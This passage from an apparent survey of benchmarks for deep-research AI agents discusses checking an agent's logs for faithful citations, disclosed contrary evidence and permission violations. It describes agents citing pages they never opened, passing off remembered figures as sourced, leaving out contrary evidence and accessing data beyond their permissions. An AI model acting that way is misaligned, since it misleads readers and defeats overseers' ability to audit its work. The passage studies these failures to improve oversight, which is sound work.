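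TRACE might even reward the agent for not opening B. Its utility score compares claims with the cited evidence, and its efficiency score generally favours shorter runs. If every step counted as 1 and none was redundant, skipping B would shorten the run from six steps to five and raise efficiency from 0.39 to 0.41.

Log checks can also raise false alarms. A program that searches for "$52 million" would miss a table that gives revenue in thousands as 52,000, or a figure that the agent had calculated from two others. A language model can recognise these cases, but it may accept a match that isn't there.

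### Why the planting test needs a second run

The log can show that the citation to B is unfaithful, since the agent can't have taken the figure from a page it never read.

Sentence 1 is harder to judge because, although the agent opened A and A supports the sentence, the model may already have known the $40 million figure. The answer and the log could look the same whether the figure came from A or from memory. A saved answer comes from only one version of the pages, so a researcher would have to change a page and run the agent again. They could add "$40 million" to C and see whether the citation moves there, or change the figure in A and see whether the answer changes too.

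The computing cost needn't be high. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting tests on Kaggle's free graphics processors, but they used small open models and controlled every passage the models read. An outsider testing a commercial agent on the live web can't edit other people's pages, and the agent may search differently on a second run.

### Process requirements and the benchmarks that test them

Metrics that score the finished answer, including those in HotpotQA, ALCE, FACTS Grounding, CiteVQA, the TREC evaluation and FACT, test none of the seven requirements below. BrowseComp-Plus records what an agent's searches returned, but doesn't test whether the agent opened each page it cites. The table covers the methods that read the log.

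| Requirement | Hirsch and colleagues | TELBench | TRACE | MiroEval | GroundEval | AgenticFinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened its sources before citing them | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Sources support its intermediate claims | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| It disclosed contrary evidence | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| It searched enough to claim that something is absent | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
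| The test assigns errors to a step or agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| The agent's actions were within its permissions | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The log is complete and independent | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means only that a method tests for something, not that it does so reliably. For example, *MiroEval* relies on a language model to judge whether a system noticed and resolved conflicts between its sources. On the text-only tasks, systems scored from 54 to 86 out of 100 on this measure.

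The first row is surprising because its requirement should be the easiest to automate. A program could compare the addresses cited in an answer with the pages the agent opened before writing it. None of the six methods reports this comparison as a separate score. Most would detect the problem in sentence 2 only because the figure is missing from the log. If the agent had read $52 million on another page and then cited B, *AgenticFinBench* would class the sentence as grounded.

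VERITAS and the planting test aren't in the table because they measure whether an agent used its sources. VERITAS covers part of the second requirement, since it scores whether the agent's reasoning properly uses search results.

### Closed systems and missing records

Much of the gap comes from commercial agents that don't reveal their logs. Du and colleagues graded only finished reports for this reason, and Hirsch and colleagues tested only open-source systems. GroundEval requires an adapter, software that runs the agent and records its tool calls. Flynt acknowledges that GroundEval currently can't test an agent whose tool calls can't be inspected.

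This probably also affects which benchmarks people build. *AgenticFinBench* compares itself with eight other benchmarks, and only two of them check a system against its own log.

Even benchmarks with access to a log usually have to treat it as complete. For TELBench, Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of 1,890 runs that contained errors, partly because real logs can have missing records and incomplete tool outputs. This filtering was sensible for a test of auditors, but auditors may do worse on ordinary logs.

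The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) discusses a partial remedy. An ordinary LLM judge sees only what it is given, whereas an "agentic" judge can use tools to look for missing evidence. In the revenue example, such a judge could open B and confirm the $52 million, but that would show only that the figure is true. To find out whether the agent had opened B, the judge would need another record of the visit, such as the website's server log.

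Independence is a property of how a company keeps its records, so a benchmark can't measure it by giving a model more questions.

### The cost of annotation

Checking a process takes much more work than checking an answer. The seven TELBench experts each spent over 300 hours on a total of 2,790 runs, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. TREC's organisers didn't have the resources to get every citation judged, even though the judging didn't cover how the systems had found the passages.

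Checking for contrary evidence is particularly laborious because someone first has to know that it exists. Suppose the company later corrected its 2025 revenue to $48 million and the agent never found the correction. The omission would not appear in the agent's log. An annotator would have to repeat the research or work with a fixed collection of documents that someone had already searched thoroughly.

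Claims that something is absent have the same difficulty. GroundEval can test them because it simulates a company and lists all 22,530 events over 60 days in a single file. If no event in the file records a review, no review took place. On the open web, nobody can list every place a document might be.

Checking permissions also requires a reference, in this case an access policy that a program can read. The issue comes up in companies, but hardly at all in most deep research benchmarks, because they use public web pages. In Flynt's test, the violation rate on questions about what an employee could have known was 12.4%, and the penalty lowered the average combined score on those questions from 0.468 to 0.359.

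### Several valid routes to one answer

A benchmark that prescribed the exact steps would be easier to score, but it would penalise agents that reached the answer in another valid way. If page E is the company's annual report and also gives the $52 million, an agent can rightly read and cite E, but a contract that required B would fail it.

GroundEval reduces this problem by leaving the order of steps open. But if the run behind a draft contract never touched E, the draft won't mention E, and a reviewer has to notice that it's missing. Flynt recommends drafting contracts from several representative runs.

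What counts as a mistake also depends on how a system divides the work. Hirsch and colleagues treat missing citations as an error by AI-Q's orchestrator but not by its planner, because the system's designers didn't intend the plan to have any. A rule that every agent must cite everything would report faults that don't affect the reader, though it would be easier to apply.

TRACE separately measures how consistently an agent repeats its strategy across runs. Chen and colleagues say this helps distinguish robust strategies from flexible ones. A low score could therefore come from an erratic agent or from one that knows several good ways to find the answer.

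### Is a checkable citation enough?

One could argue that the process doesn't matter as long as the reader can check the final citation. Whatever the agent did, a reader who opens B and D will find the $52 million in B and see that D doesn't establish the cause of the growth. Opening two pages is much easier than reading a log and doesn't require trusting the company that supplied it.

Some evidence supports this view. In *AgenticFinBench*, the share of claims without support in the log that were true ranged from 43% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness to 91% for GPT-6 Astra, so treating every such claim as a hallucination would produce many false alarms. In TELBench, gaps in the evidence were the most common type of error, but runs that contained them were less likely to fail than runs with several rarer errors, such as missed checks.

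The argument seems right for a single fact on a stable public page. If the reader opens the page and its source is reliable, knowing how the agent found the page adds little.

It is less convincing for a long report, because few people will check every citation. If 81% of a report's citations are supported, roughly the rate Du and colleagues found for Gemini's agent, a reader who checks five at random has about a one in three chance of finding no problem. More thorough tests of the citations would help, even without the log. But the log would still matter to someone deciding whether to use the agent for thousands of future questions. An agent that supplies figures from memory may be right about a well-known company and wrong about an obscure one, so they would want to know how often it relies on memory.

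Some statements also can't be settled by a citation. If the agent had added that the company made no other acquisitions that year, a page listing one acquisition wouldn't prove it. The reader would have to know where the agent searched. Citations also don't show what the agent left out. Suppose it had opened a page with the corrected figure of $48 million, which would make the growth 20%, and left that figure out of its answer. B would still support sentence 2, and a reader who checked only the citations would have no reason to doubt the answer.

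Other people may need to know how a system reached its answer even when the reader doesn't. An employer needs to know if an agent reached a correct answer by retrieving another user's private information, and a developer needs to trace an unsupported sentence to the part of the system that produced it.

A program could check every answer for cited pages that the agent never opened, and people could examine a random sample of runs more closely, so nobody would have to read the whole log of every answer to meet these needs. When an answer claims that something is absent or informs a decision with serious consequences, its log would have to be available, along with an independent record of any action that matters.
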